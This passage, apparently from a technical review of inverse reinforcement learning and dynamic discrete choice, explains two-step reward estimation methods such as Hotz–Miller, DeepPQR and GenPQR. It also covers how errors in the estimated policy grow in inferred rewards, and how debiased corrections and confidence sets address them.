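Hotz and Miller's method also requires the records to contain everything that persistently affects the agent's decisions. They give the example of workers deciding whether to stay in a job. A worker's belief about how well the job suits them builds up over time and influences every later choice. Because the data don't include this belief, the observer cannot estimate choice probabilities for workers who hold a given belief. An observer using the nested method could instead model how such beliefs develop.

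Finally, the two-step method requires knowing where actions lead. Sterilisation made this easy in the contraception study because it is permanent, so researchers could calculate its value without predicting further choices. *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) extended the approach to problems without such a final action by simulating possible futures.

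With an anchor, the simulated agent must take the anchor at every step. In the machine example, the agent replaces the machine every month. Starting from Good, the simulation adds −log 0.05 each month, discounted, for a total of 29.96. Kang warns that letting the simulated agent follow the estimated policy would solve a different equation. Simulation also requires an estimate of the transition probabilities, which is very hard to obtain when states consist of many continuous measurements.

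### Classification followed by regression

Newer versions of the two-step method use regression to avoid estimating transition probabilities. Each row of the data records a state, an action and the next state. We can assign a value to each next state and fit a regression that predicts this value from the current state and action. The regression estimates the expected next value, which is all that the equations above require from the transitions.

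Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) apply this idea with neural networks in *Deep PQR*. They estimate the policy, then Q, then the reward. For the policy, they use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning but ignore the part meant to separate the reward from the shaping, since they need only the log policy. Any other method that estimates action probabilities would also work.

To estimate Q, DeepPQR first fits a network h(s) to Q(s,a₀), the Q of the anchor action, using only the rows in which the agent took that action. When the anchor reward is zero, the target for each row is γ(h(s′) − log π(a₀|s′)), where h is the network from the previous round and the expression in brackets is the estimated value of the next state. After enough rounds, the Hotz–Miller inversion gives the Q of every other action. DeepPQR then fits a regression on all the rows to predict the next state's value from the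 current state and action, and subtracts γ times this prediction from Q to get the reward.

Geng and colleagues used DeepPQR to study which routes airlines choose to enter, with data on 11 airlines and 1,770 possible markets between 60 metropolitan areas. Their anchor was staying out of a market, which they assigned zero profit. The five most rewarding markets for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub, which makes sense because a hub lowers the cost of connecting routes.

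Geng and colleagues then used the inferred rewards to predict what would happen if every market had more non-stop competitors, from five up to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, especially the smaller ones, but American Airlines became more likely to. They suspect that a variable missing from the data explains this result. For example, strong demand on a route may attract both American and its competitors, and the method would then wrongly count the competitors as part of what attracts American. An anchor cannot correct for such a missing variable.

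DeepPQR also depends on having enough anchor rows. If the machine's records cover 1,000 months that began with a Good machine, only about 50 of those months can help estimate the anchor's Q in that state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* presents a generalised version, GenPQR, which learns from the rows for every action. It also replaces the anchor with the broader normalisation in which the average reward under a reference policy μ is a known function g(s). Its steps are:

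1. Train a classifier to predict the action from the state, and take the logarithms of its probabilities, û(s,a).
2. Choose μ and g, and set a function F(s,a) to zero everywhere.
3. For each row, compute the target û(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) F(s′,a′), summing over actions a′.
4. Fit a regression that predicts this target from the state and action, and make it the new F. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until F settles or for a fixed number of rounds.
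5. Compute the reward as r(s,a) = F(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) F(s,b) + g(s), summing over actions b.

F is a Q-function, though not the agent's. It is the total reward that taking action a and then following μ would yield if the reward were the log policy minus g.

To see why the last step gives the right answer, write M(s) for the average of F under μ. When F has settled,

F(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) M(s′).

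Any function of the state can serve as V in a reward that reproduces the policy. Choosing V = −M gives the reward log π(a|s) − M(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) M(s′), which equals F(s,a) − M(s) + g(s) by the equation for F. The average of this reward under μ is M(s) − M(s) + g(s) = g(s), as required.

In the machine example, μ always replaces and g is zero. After one round, F is the log policy. After two rounds, F for a Good machine is −0.675 for running and −5.692 for replacing, and the difference, 5.017, is already the correct reward. With more rounds, both values would keep falling, eventually to −24.94 and −29.96, but by the same amount, so their difference would not change. Two rounds are enough here because replacing leads to the same state whatever the machine's condition, but most problems need more.

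Unlike DeepPQR, GenPQR needs no final regression to obtain the reward. It can use a different anchor in each state, and it works for continuous actions such as a dose or a steering angle, where an agent may never repeat an action exactly. If the observer later prefers another normalisation, they can keep the classifier and rerun only the regressions. In simulations, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR when anchor actions were rare.

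Both methods take logarithms of estimated probabilities, so a probability close to zero can produce a very large negative number. The usual remedy is to set a minimum probability. A minimum of 0.01 stops any logarithm from falling below about −4.6, but it also gives the same logarithm to an action the agent takes once in a hundred times and one it takes once in a million.

Repeated regression can also fail to converge. Kang describes an example with two states, in which the first leads to the second, the second leads to itself, and both have a true value of zero. Suppose the regression must give the second state exactly twice the value of the first, 99% of the rows come from the first state, and γ is 0.99. Each round then multiplies the previous estimate by 1.94, so any nonzero starting estimate grows without limit. A regression that could value the two states separately would converge to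 zero. Divergence is possible because the data visit the states in different proportions from an agent that always takes the reference action, as they normally do when the reference is an anchor.

### When the records hold outcomes but not actions

Some records contain states and outcomes but not the agent's actions. A log might include the machine's condition and the month's profit but not whether the owner replaced the machine. The classifier then has no actions to predict, so the first step is impossible.

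Outcomes alone do not determine the reward for each action. Suppose profit measures the owner's reward and averages 1.04 in months that begin with a Worn machine. The owner might replace half of these machines and earn an average of 2.07 from running each of the others, or might never replace them and earn an average of 1.04 from running each one.

The extra step is to obtain a second set of records, with actions and next states, from agents who follow the same policy in the same environment. GenPQR can combine the two sets. The classifier estimates π from the records with actions, and a regression of outcomes on states estimates g(s) from the records with outcomes, as in the hospital example. Setting μ = π then completes the normalisation without an anchor. For the machine, g is 4.77 when Good and 1.04 when Worn. The calculation gives 5.02 and 2.07 for running, as before, and also gives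 0 for replacing, which the observer no longer has to assume.

Using logged outcomes to compute the reward works only if the average outcome of each action in each state equals the agent's reward, in the same units. Profit in dollars must be divided by the temperature in dollars before being combined with log probabilities. The outcome must also include everything the agent cares about. If an owner dislikes the disruption of a replacement as well as its cost, a profit log will miss part of the reward.

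Sometimes the observer can work out the missing actions from the states instead. A machine that is Good next month must have been replaced, and one that is Worn must have been run, so the observer can reconstruct every decision from a monthly log of the machine's condition. If two actions can lead to the same next state, the observer can't tell from the log which one the agent took and needs the second set of records.

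## How do errors in the estimated policy grow in the reward?

The owner in the machine example replaces a Good machine with probability 0.05 and a Worn one with probability 0.5. Suppose the observer knows the second probability exactly but estimates the first from records of 1,000 months that began with a Good machine. About 50 of those months should include a replacement, but 40 would not be unusual, and the estimate would then be 0.04. The two-step calculation would give a reward of 5.45 for running a Good machine and 2.27 for running a Worn one, while the correct values are 5.02 and 2.07. The error in the Good machine's replacement probability therefore also makes the reward for running a Worn machine about 10% too high.

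Suppose another owner replaces a Good machine in one month out of 100, and the observer estimates one in 1,000. The observer then infers a reward of 12.5 instead of 8.1 for running a Good machine, and 5.6 instead of 3.5 for running a Worn one. This error is slightly smaller than the first in percentage points, but it changes the reward for running a Good machine ten times as much.

### Rare actions

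The calculation uses the logarithm of each probability, so the error in the logarithm depends on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability. Estimating 0.04 when the true probability is 0.05 changes the logarithm by 0.22, while estimating 0.001 when it is 0.01 changes the logarithm by 2.30.

For a rare action, the typical error in the logarithm of its estimated probability is about one divided by the square root of the number of times the action appears in the records. With 50 replacements the error is 0.14, and with 10 it is 0.32. To reduce it to 0.1, the observer needs about 1,900 months that began with a Good machine if the true replacement rate is 0.05, 9,900 if it is 0.01, and 100,000 if it is 0.001.

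With only 1,000 months of records and a true replacement rate of 0.001, there is a 37% chance that the records contain no replacement of a Good machine. The estimated probability is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. Setting a minimum probability of 0.01 avoids this, but the reward for running a Good machine is then estimated as 8.1 instead of the true 12.5, and more data will not correct the error.

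Under softmax choice, if one of two actions is worse by five times the temperature, the agent takes it 0.7% of the time. Agents with strong preferences and steady habits therefore take some actions with the small probabilities that are hardest to estimate.

### How an error reaches other states

The value of a Good machine is a discounted sum along a path on which the owner replaces the machine every month. The machine is Good in every month of that path, so the same error of 0.22 enters every term, and the value is off by ten times as much, 2.23. A Worn machine joins the path a month later, so its value is off by 2.01.

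Most of this error cancels in the last step. The reward for running a Good machine is its Q minus the discounted value of having a Worn machine next month. Both are too high by similar amounts, so the difference is off by only 0.43. The reward for running a Worn machine is off by 0.20.

The errors do not always cancel like this. Suppose a worker has job A or job B and each month either stays or switches. The observer knows how much the worker values a month in each job, so staying is the anchor. The discount factor is again 0.9. The observer estimates the worker's behaviour in job A exactly, but puts the probability of staying in job B at 0.76 when it is really 0.80. The logarithm of that probability is off by 0.05, and because staying in B leads back to B, the value of having job B is off by 0.51. Staying in A never leads to B, so the value of having job A is correct and has no error to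 cancel the one in B. The estimated reward for switching from A to B is therefore 0.46 too low, nine times the error in the logarithm. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would be 5.1 too low.

### Experts who never make a mistake

If the observer assumes that the agent always acts optimally, instead of following softmax choice, errors in the policy matter in a different way.

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied this case. Many rewards make an expert's policy optimal, so they compared two whole sets: the rewards that fit the true policy and transitions, and the rewards that fit the estimated ones. They proved that for every reward in the true set, the estimated set contains one that differs from it, in each state and for each action, by at most

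ζ(s,a) × [1 if the estimate allows a but the expert never takes it, otherwise 0] + γ |Σ (p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′)|.

Here ζ(s,a) is how much worse action a is than the best action in state s, and p̂ is the estimate of the transition probabilities. The proof starts from the true reward and keeps its values and its penalties for bad actions. The resulting reward fits the estimated policy except where that policy takes a penalised action. Removing the penalty there changes the reward by ζ(s,a).

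Suppose the machine's owner has the same rewards as before but never makes a mistake, so they always run a Good machine and always replace a Worn one. Replacing a Good machine would be worse than running it by 2.64. If a clerk accidentally records one such replacement, the observer has to conclude that the two actions are equally good in the Good state, and the reward may have to change by 2.64 to make them so. This is true whether the false entry is one in 20 or one in 20,000. The difference between the actions can be as large as the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, so the error can again be larger when the agent is patient.

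The observer can avoid the policy term altogether by identifying just one action that the expert takes in each state. This ensures that the estimated set contains a reward close to each true one, but the set may also contain rewards that are far from all the true ones. If the expert is indifferent between two actions and uses both, an observer who has seen only one of them might infer that the other is terrible. Metelli and colleagues note that ruling this out requires identifying every action the expert takes. The two requirements are the same when the expert is deterministic.

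Even when the two sets are close, an algorithm must still choose one reward from the estimated set, and the theorem does not guarantee that this reward is close to the expert's actual reward.

*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) extends the result to problems with a fixed number of steps, H, where the number of remaining steps replaces 1/(1 − γ). Its policy term multiplies the penalty by the difference between the true and estimated action probabilities, which agrees with the earlier result when both policies are deterministic. If the estimated policy is random, the earlier form is safer, because even an action with an estimated probability of 1% has to tie for best.

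If the observer can ask a deterministic expert what to do in any state, one answer per state settles the policy, and the rest of the effort goes into learning where actions lead. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that with S states and A actions, estimating the set of fitting rewards to accuracy ε takes at least on the order of

H³SA (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

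samples, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this, up to logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon therefore requires about eight times as many samples.

These results assume the observer can try any action in any state. Lindner and colleagues drop that assumption with an algorithm that has to reach states by moving through the environment. It heads for the states where the reward is still most uncertain, and in the worst case it needs no more samples, up to logarithmic factors, than if it could sample any state directly.

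### A bound for softmax choice

For softmax choice, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a bound for GenPQR, the method that trains a classifier and then runs repeated regressions. Measure every error as a root mean square over the states and actions in the records. Then

error in r ≤ √C₁ × { error in Q + (1 + γ√C₂ / (1 − γ)) × error in log π }.

The error in Q comes from the regressions, taking the estimated policy as given. The rest of the bound describes how errors in that policy grow in the reward.

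C₁ and C₂ together measure coverage. C₁ is the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s), the probability that the reference policy μ takes an action in a given state divided by the probability that the agent does. If μ always takes an anchor action that the agent takes only 5% of the time in some state, C₁ is at least 20. C₂ is C₁ multiplied by two more ratios. The first is large if an agent following μ would spend much of its time in states that are rare in the records. The second is large if the recorded behaviour leads to states that an agent following μ would seldom visit.

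The factor 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the error along the path that μ follows, as in the job example. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The error in the reward depends heavily on the choice of μ. The next table shows how the machine's rewards change under three normalisations when the observer estimates 0.04 instead of 0.05. The last column is the root-mean-square error in the reward divided by the root-mean-square error in the log policy.

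| Assumption | C₁ | Run, Good | Run, Worn | Replace, Good | Replace, Worn | Growth of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing is worth 0 | 20 | +0.43 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 |
| The two actions average 0 in each state | 10 | +0.16 | +0.05 | −0.16 | −0.05 | 3.5 |
| Running is worth 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | +0.01 | 1.0 |

An anchor action needs to appear often in the data, and the observer needs to assume the right reward for it. Using the more common action, running the machine, stops the error from growing. But it wrongly assumes that running a Good machine is worth the same to the owner as running a Worn one, when it is worth more. Even with a perfect policy estimate, the observer would conclude that the owner enjoys replacing Worn machines, with a reward of 0.58. Converting the result back to the correct anchor would bring back the larger error.

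The bound is also loose. In the middle row of the table, it allows the error to grow 127-fold, but the error actually grows 3.5-fold. In the top row it gives no guarantee, because an owner who replaced the machine every month would never have a Worn one, which makes C₂ infinite. The calculation still works in that case. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar bound on the error in Q, also with a factor of 1/(1 − γ), but it measures coverage along paths that start from the recorded states, and this measure is finite for the machine.

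### When behaviour is nearly deterministic

The bound takes the error in the log policy as given, but a classifier usually minimises the average negative log probability of the agent's actions, which is not very sensitive to mistakes about rare actions. Estimating a probability as 0.001 when it is really 0.01 raises this loss by 0.014, the same amount as estimating 0.417 when it is really 0.5. The error in the log probability is 2.30 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

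*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* assumes that no true or estimated probability is below some minimum p, and multiplies the classifier's error by √(2/p). When p is 0.001, this factor is about 45. The paper warns that the resulting error term can be large when behaviour is nearly deterministic, for example at low temperatures.

This factor is probably too pessimistic. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* replaces it with one that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, which for the same minimum is about 3, up to a constant. The smaller factor is possible because a root mean square over the records gives little weight to actions that rarely appear in them. Rare actions can still cause serious problems. If the anchor is rare, its error spreads to other rewards and C₁ is large. The observer may also particularly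 want to know the reward of a rare action, and an average over the records gives little information about that reward.

### What happened in simulations

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tests GenPQR against DeepPQR, the earlier method that learns the anchor's Q only from rows where the agent took the anchor. The simulated agent had five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, each state consisted of five continuous measurements, and each trajectory had ten steps. The simulation satisfied the assumptions that the agent follows softmax choice and that the anchor has zero reward, so any error in the reward came from estimation. Both methods started from the same estimated policy, and every figure is an average over 100 runs.

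| Trajectories | Share of steps with the anchor | Mean squared error, DeepPQR | Mean squared error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With 200 trajectories, DeepPQR had only 311 anchor rows to learn from. Its disadvantage nearly disappeared once it had 6,280. In another test, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 while keeping 2,500 trajectories cut the anchor rows from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

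The quality of the policy estimate also mattered. With 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had a mean squared error of 0.37 when an ordinary classifier supplied the policy and 0.63 when adversarial inverse reinforcement learning did. The average loss on new data was 1.546 for the classifier and 1.608 for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a difference that would look small to someone who only wanted to predict actions. When boosted decision trees replaced the neural network in the regression step, the error was 1.07 with either policy, because the regressions were then the main source of error.

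Another test had 20 actions and a second set of records containing outcomes but no actions. With 5,000 trajectories in the second set, GenPQR's error was 0.21. Giving it the true policy and the true average outcomes reduced the error to 0.10, so about half of the 0.21 came from estimating them.

GenPQR ran only eight rounds of regression in these tests, so the bound allows 43% (0.9⁸) of the initial error in Q to remain, before accounting for coverage. The good results suggest that the differences between actions, which determine the reward, converge sooner than the overall level of Q, as they did for the machine.

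### How much data is enough

In GenPQR's bound, the errors from the classifier and the regressions both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows, provided the classes of functions they can learn are simple enough. Halving these errors therefore takes four times as much data. If the regressions cannot represent their target Q-function, the resulting error remains however much data there is.

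The factor 1/(1 − γ) can be avoided. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* picks, from all the rewards that produce the policy, the one with the smallest mean square over the agent's usual states and actions. This reward is the temperature times the log policy, with any part that shaping could account for projected out. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so the error in the reward is at most the temperature times the error in the log policy, whatever the discount factor.

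However, the reward with the smallest mean square is usually not the agent's own, and changing to an anchor afterwards can increase the error again. The argument also assumes that the observer can compute the projection exactly, which requires knowing the transitions. When the observer has to approximate the transitions, a factor of 1/(1 − γ) reappears in that part of the error.

The same work derives how fast the error can shrink when states consist of d continuous measurements. Let β describe how smoothly the agent's Q-function varies with those measurements. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mean squared error falls in proportion to N raised to the power −2β/(2β + d), where N is the number of recorded steps. A matching lower bound shows that no method can beat this rate on every problem of this kind, even if it knows the right shaping. When β = 2, reducing the mean squared error tenfold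 takes about 18 times as much data if d = 1 and about 3,200 times as much if d = 10. Consecutive steps also tend to resemble each other, so a long record of an agent that changes state slowly contains less information than the same number of independent steps.

An observer can avoid much of this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features and fitting the weights directly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. It also proves that no method can improve on this rate when transitions are deterministic and the true reward is such a sum. As with Rust's cost function, the records do not need to cover every state. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of those features, the estimate converges at the same rate to the best available approximation.

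This guarantee measures errors by their effect on behaviour. If a combination of features hardly changes what the agent does, its estimated weight can be far off while the measured error stays small. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound for transferring rewards from one environment to another in which the same problem appears explicitly, as a separate factor that grows when the demonstrations only weakly identify some directions of the reward.

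Simplifying assumptions can also be fragile if the observer applies them after estimating the policy. Shehab and colleagues look for rewards that change rarely over time or use few features, and they point out that small errors in the policy can destroy this structure. Even if an agent's tastes never change, its recorded action frequencies will vary slightly from step to step, so a reward that fits them exactly will seem to change at every step too. Shehab and colleagues therefore accept any reward that fits some policy within the margin of error.

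### Planning less far ahead when data are few

Since a high discount factor makes errors grow, an observer with little data may do better by assuming a lower one than the agent really has. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this idea for deterministic experts. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ̂ the one the observer uses, and R the largest possible reward. With N recorded decisions and probability at least 1 − δ, the value lost by following the inferred policy instead of the expert's is at most

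(2R / (1 − γ̂)²) × √(log(|S||Π| / 2δ) / 2N) + R(γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

|S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂. The first term is the error from limited data. It grows with γ̂, partly because more policies can be optimal when the agent looks further ahead. The second term is the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor, and it vanishes when γ̂ = γ₀. Somewhere in between there may be a best compromise.

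Xu and colleagues tested this on four kinds of grid world with a true discount factor of 0.99, using one algorithm based on linear programming and another based on maximum entropy. They counted the states in which the inferred policy chose a different action from the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four kinds of grid world, with every amount of data. It was high with very few records, because looking ahead helped the algorithm predict what the expert would do in states missing from the data. It then fell sharply as data were added and slowly rose again. Holding back 20% of the data and choosing the discount factor that best predicted it worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

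The experiments are better evidence than the bound. In a problem with 100 states, four actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and a true discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible loss is 100. If nearly every policy can be optimal at that discount factor and the observer uses it, the bound falls below 100 only after about 2.4 million recorded decisions. The expert's whole policy could be read from just 100 decisions, one from each state.

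The argument about the number of policies also depends on Xu and colleagues holding fixed which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. If the observer could choose rewards freely, they could make any policy optimal at any discount factor by rewarding its actions, so a shorter horizon would not rule out any policies.

Matching the expert's actions more often does not mean that the reward is more accurate. Suppose the observer assumes that the owner never thinks ahead. Misjudging how often the owner replaces a Good machine then has no effect on the estimated reward for running a Worn one, and about half as much effect as before on the estimated reward for running a Good one. But even with a perfect estimate of the policy, the estimated reward is 0 instead of 2.07 for running a Worn machine, and 2.94 instead of 5.02 for running a Good one.

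## Can the effect of policy errors be corrected?

An observer can remove most of the effect of policy errors without a better estimate of the policy if the question has a short numerical answer, such as the cost of replacing an engine or the difference in value between two policies. The observer uses the recorded actions a second time to measure how far off the policy estimate is on average, then adjusts the answer accordingly.

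### Why a machine-learned policy gives biased answers

Suppose the records of the machine contain hundreds of sensor readings instead of the labels Good and Worn. No two months have the same readings, so the observer can't count how often the owner replaced a machine in each state and has to train a classifier. A classifier that fitted all the noise in the data would give wildly varying probabilities. Programmers therefore regularise it, for instance by penalising large weights or averaging over similar months. This makes the estimates vary less but biases them, often towards the overall average. If the owner replaces 5% of machines in good condition and 50% of worn ones, the classifier might estimate 6% for those in good condition.

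Semenova (2018), in *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice*, points out that this bias shrinks more slowly than ordinary sampling error and carries over from the estimated policy into the inferred preferences. The effect is first-order, meaning that the error in the inferred preferences is roughly proportional to the error in the policy. With replacement as the anchor, the value of a Good machine is −10 log p, where p is the probability of replacing it. If p is 0.05, the value is 29.96. Estimating p as 0.06 gives 28.13, which is 1.82 too low. Halving the error in p, with an estimate of 0.055, makes the value 0.95 too low.

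Confidence intervals also become misleading. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and the standard error measures only random variation. If the bias is as large as one standard error, the interval contains the true value 83% of the time. If the observer then collects 16 times as much data, the standard error falls to a quarter of its previous size, but a flexible learner's bias may only halve. The bias would then be two standard errors, and the interval would contain the true value only 48% of the time.

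### Cancelling the first-order error

*Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation* (Chernozhukov, Escanciano and colleagues, 2018) gives a general method for correcting the effect of policy errors. The correction depends on how strongly the answer responds to a change in the policy and how far the estimated policy is from the true one on average.

For the Good machine, the answer −10 log p has derivative −10/p with respect to p. The error in p can be measured by averaging y minus the estimate over months not used to train the classifier, where y is 1 if the owner replaced the machine that month and 0 otherwise. With an estimate of 0.06, this average is about 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01. Multiplying it by −10/0.06 gives a correction of 1.67, which raises the answer from 28.13 to 29.80 and leaves an error of 0.16. If the estimate is 0.055, the correction reduces the error from 0.95 to 0.04.

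In this small example the observer could use the observed rate of 5%. That is impossible when every state is different, because a single month's y minus its estimated probability is almost entirely noise. But the correction requires only the weighted average of these differences over thousands of months, which is accurate. The method therefore works for averages but cannot correct the inferred reward separately at every point of a continuous state space.

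In general, write θ(π) for the answer that a policy π implies, D for how strongly it responds to small changes in π, and D̂ for an estimate of D. Then

[θ(π̂) − D̂·(π̂ − π)] − θ(π) = (D − D̂)·(π̂ − π) + terms of order (π̂ − π)².

The square brackets contain the corrected answer. The observer doesn't know π, but the recorded actions average to π, so they can be used in its place. The correction removes the plug-in error D·(π̂ − π) and leaves second-order terms, which are products of errors. If the errors in π̂ and D̂ both shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2). With enough data, it is then negligible compared with the standard error, and the usual confidence interval is valid.

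At the best possible convergence rate from the previous section, the policy error shrinks fast enough to meet this condition only if the smoothness β of the Q-function is more than half the number of continuous measurements. When β is 2, the condition holds with three measurements but not with four. Problems with more measurements need additional structure, for example that only a few of the measurements matter.

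The observer must also fit the policy on separate data from that used to compute the correction. A classifier that had memorised its training months would predict every action in them perfectly, so y minus the estimate would be zero and the correction would vanish. The usual procedure, called cross-fitting, is to divide the records into, say, five parts, train on four, compute the correction on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. This lets every record contribute to both steps. With trajectories, each whole trajectory should stay in one part, since its steps depend on one another.

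In a dynamic problem, the plug-in calculation also uses estimates of expected future values, and each estimate needs its own correction term. Chernozhukov and colleagues derive these terms for problems with a renewal action, such as replacing an engine, after which the earlier state no longer matters. An error in the estimated policy at one state distorts the estimated future value of every decision that could lead there, so the correction weights each state according to the decisions that tend to precede it.

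Semenova extends the approach to problems without a renewal action, including competition between firms, where behaviour may only narrow the preferences to a range. The observer compares the agent's actual strategy with a deliberately worse one, such as tossing a coin. Under the true preferences, the actual strategy must do at least as well, so each comparison can rule out some candidate preferences. After correction for policy errors, the estimated range approaches the true one as fast as if the observer had known the policy exactly.

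### How well the correction works in simulation

Chernozhukov and colleagues tested their correction on a simulated problem loosely based on Rust's bus engines. Running an engine cost 3 times the square root of its wear, and replacing it cost 4. Each data set contained 1,000 decisions by one agent, who replaced the engine about one time in eight. They estimated the policy with five kinds of learner and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, and coverage is how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value.

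| Learner | Estimator | Running cost: bias | Spread | Coverage | Replacement cost: bias | Spread | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | plug-in | −0.24 | 0.08 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.32 | 86% |
| | corrected | −0.05 | 0.06 | 95% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 92% |
| Quadratic regression | plug-in | 0.00 | 0.049 | 91% | 0.14 | 0.33 | 89% |
| | corrected | 0.00 | 0.085 | 95% | 0.01 | 0.39 | 92% |
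| Logit lasso | plug-in | −0.12 | 0.06 | 74% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 84% |
| | corrected | −0.09 | 0.08 | 93% | 0.01 | 0.36 | 95% |
| Random forest | plug-in | −0.15 | 0.09 | 91% | −0.44 | 0.50 | 98% |
| | corrected | 0.00 | 0.06 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.44 | 98% |
| Boosted trees | plug-in | −0.10 | 0.08 | 99% | −0.28 | 0.50 | 99% |
| | corrected | 0.03 | 0.07 | 99% | 0.09 | 0.47 | 97% |

The improvement was greatest for kernel regression, which averages over similar states. Its plug-in estimate of the running cost had a bias three times its spread, so almost no interval contained the true value. The correction removed most of the bias and reduced the spread.

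When there is little bias to remove, the correction makes the estimate noisier. With quadratic regression, the plug-in estimate of the running cost was already unbiased, and correcting it increased the spread from 0.049 to 0.085.

A poor estimate can also have good coverage. The plug-in random forest was off by 0.44 on average for the replacement cost, but its intervals were so wide that 98% of them contained the true value. The lasso, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, kept most of its bias in the running cost after correction. A bias of that size would normally reduce coverage to about 80%, so the reported 93% suggests that the intervals were wider than the spread of the estimates justified. The *Supplement to "Locally Robust Semiparametric Estimation"* (Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error of plug-in estimates based on the lasso does not in general shrink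 in proportion to 1/√n.

### Corrections when the reward can be any function

The reward in the simulation had two parameters, whereas Van der Laan and colleagues allow it to be any bounded function of state and action. With the log policy as the reward, a comparison between policies depends only on the agent's policy and the transitions, and they correct for errors in the estimates of both.

The correction estimates the value of a given policy by weighting each recorded step according to how much more often that policy would reach the state and take the action than the agent did. For an owner who replaces a Good machine every month, the weight on a recorded replacement is 10/0.06, the same factor as in the calculation above. A further term corrects errors in the estimated Q-function, so the observer doesn't need to estimate the transition probabilities.

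The method also covers an agent who loses one of its options and chooses optimally among the rest. This requires another term, because the new policy depends on the estimates. If the observer adds a normalisation, such as an anchor action, the method can also value policies under a different discount factor or estimate the coefficients of a simple summary of the reward, such as an average replacement cost.

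These guarantees assume softmax choice, a known discount factor and independent trajectories. The probability of every action must also stay above some fixed minimum in every state. This last assumption matters in practice. If the owner replaced a Good machine only once in 1,000 months, a single recorded replacement would have a weight of 10,000. The policy error must still shrink faster than n^(−1/4). More accurate weights can't make up for a slower rate, because the remainder also includes the squared policy error as a separate term.

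Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with two continuous measurements and four actions, repeating each experiment 300 times. For the value of a fixed policy, the bias of the plug-in estimate grew from 0.046 with 2,500 trajectories to 0.082 with 10,000, while the bias of the corrected estimate fell from 0.036 to 0.014. The total error, which combines bias and spread, was almost the same for both methods with 2,500 trajectories, but the correction nearly halved it with 10,000. For an agent who had to choose again from fewer actions, the correction reduced the size of the bias at 10,000 trajectories from 0.064 to 0.009. Across all the tests, the corrected intervals contained the true value 90% to 97% of the time.

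A reanalysis of the data behind Hotz and Miller's contraception study, using records of 2,104 couples, estimated that removing sterilisation as an option would change the expected discounted number of births per couple by −0.006, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006, when the discount factor is 0.9. Most couples who would have chosen sterilisation would use temporary contraception instead.

### Keeping every reward that fits

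An observer can also keep every reward compatible with the uncertainty in the estimated policy. If the owner replaced a Good machine in 50 of 1,000 months, a 95% interval for the true replacement rate runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. If replacement is the anchor and the rate for Worn machines is known, the reward for running a Good machine then lies between 4.50 and 5.55.

Shehab and colleagues do this for all states at once. They keep every reward r for which some value function V satisfies

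|r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) − log π̂(a|s)| ≤ b(s,a),

where b(s,a) is a margin of error for the log probability. From this set they then choose the simplest reward. The approach needs no derivatives, and it can retain the ambiguity from potential shaping along with the sampling error.

However, the method counts actions separately in each state, which limits it to small problems. Its margins are also very wide for rare actions, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin on the probability of a rare action as on that of a common one. For the 50 replacements in 1,000 months, the 95% margin on the log probability would be 6.1, although the typical error is only 0.14. At the 99.99% confidence level that Shehab and colleagues used, the formula gives no finite margin until the records cover about 2,000 such months.

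In their experiment, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, and its reward changed five times. The method found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 recorded trajectories and 3.5 with a million. It needed eight million to find all five reliably. When it had too little data, its errors were always underestimates.

### Fitting behaviour and values together

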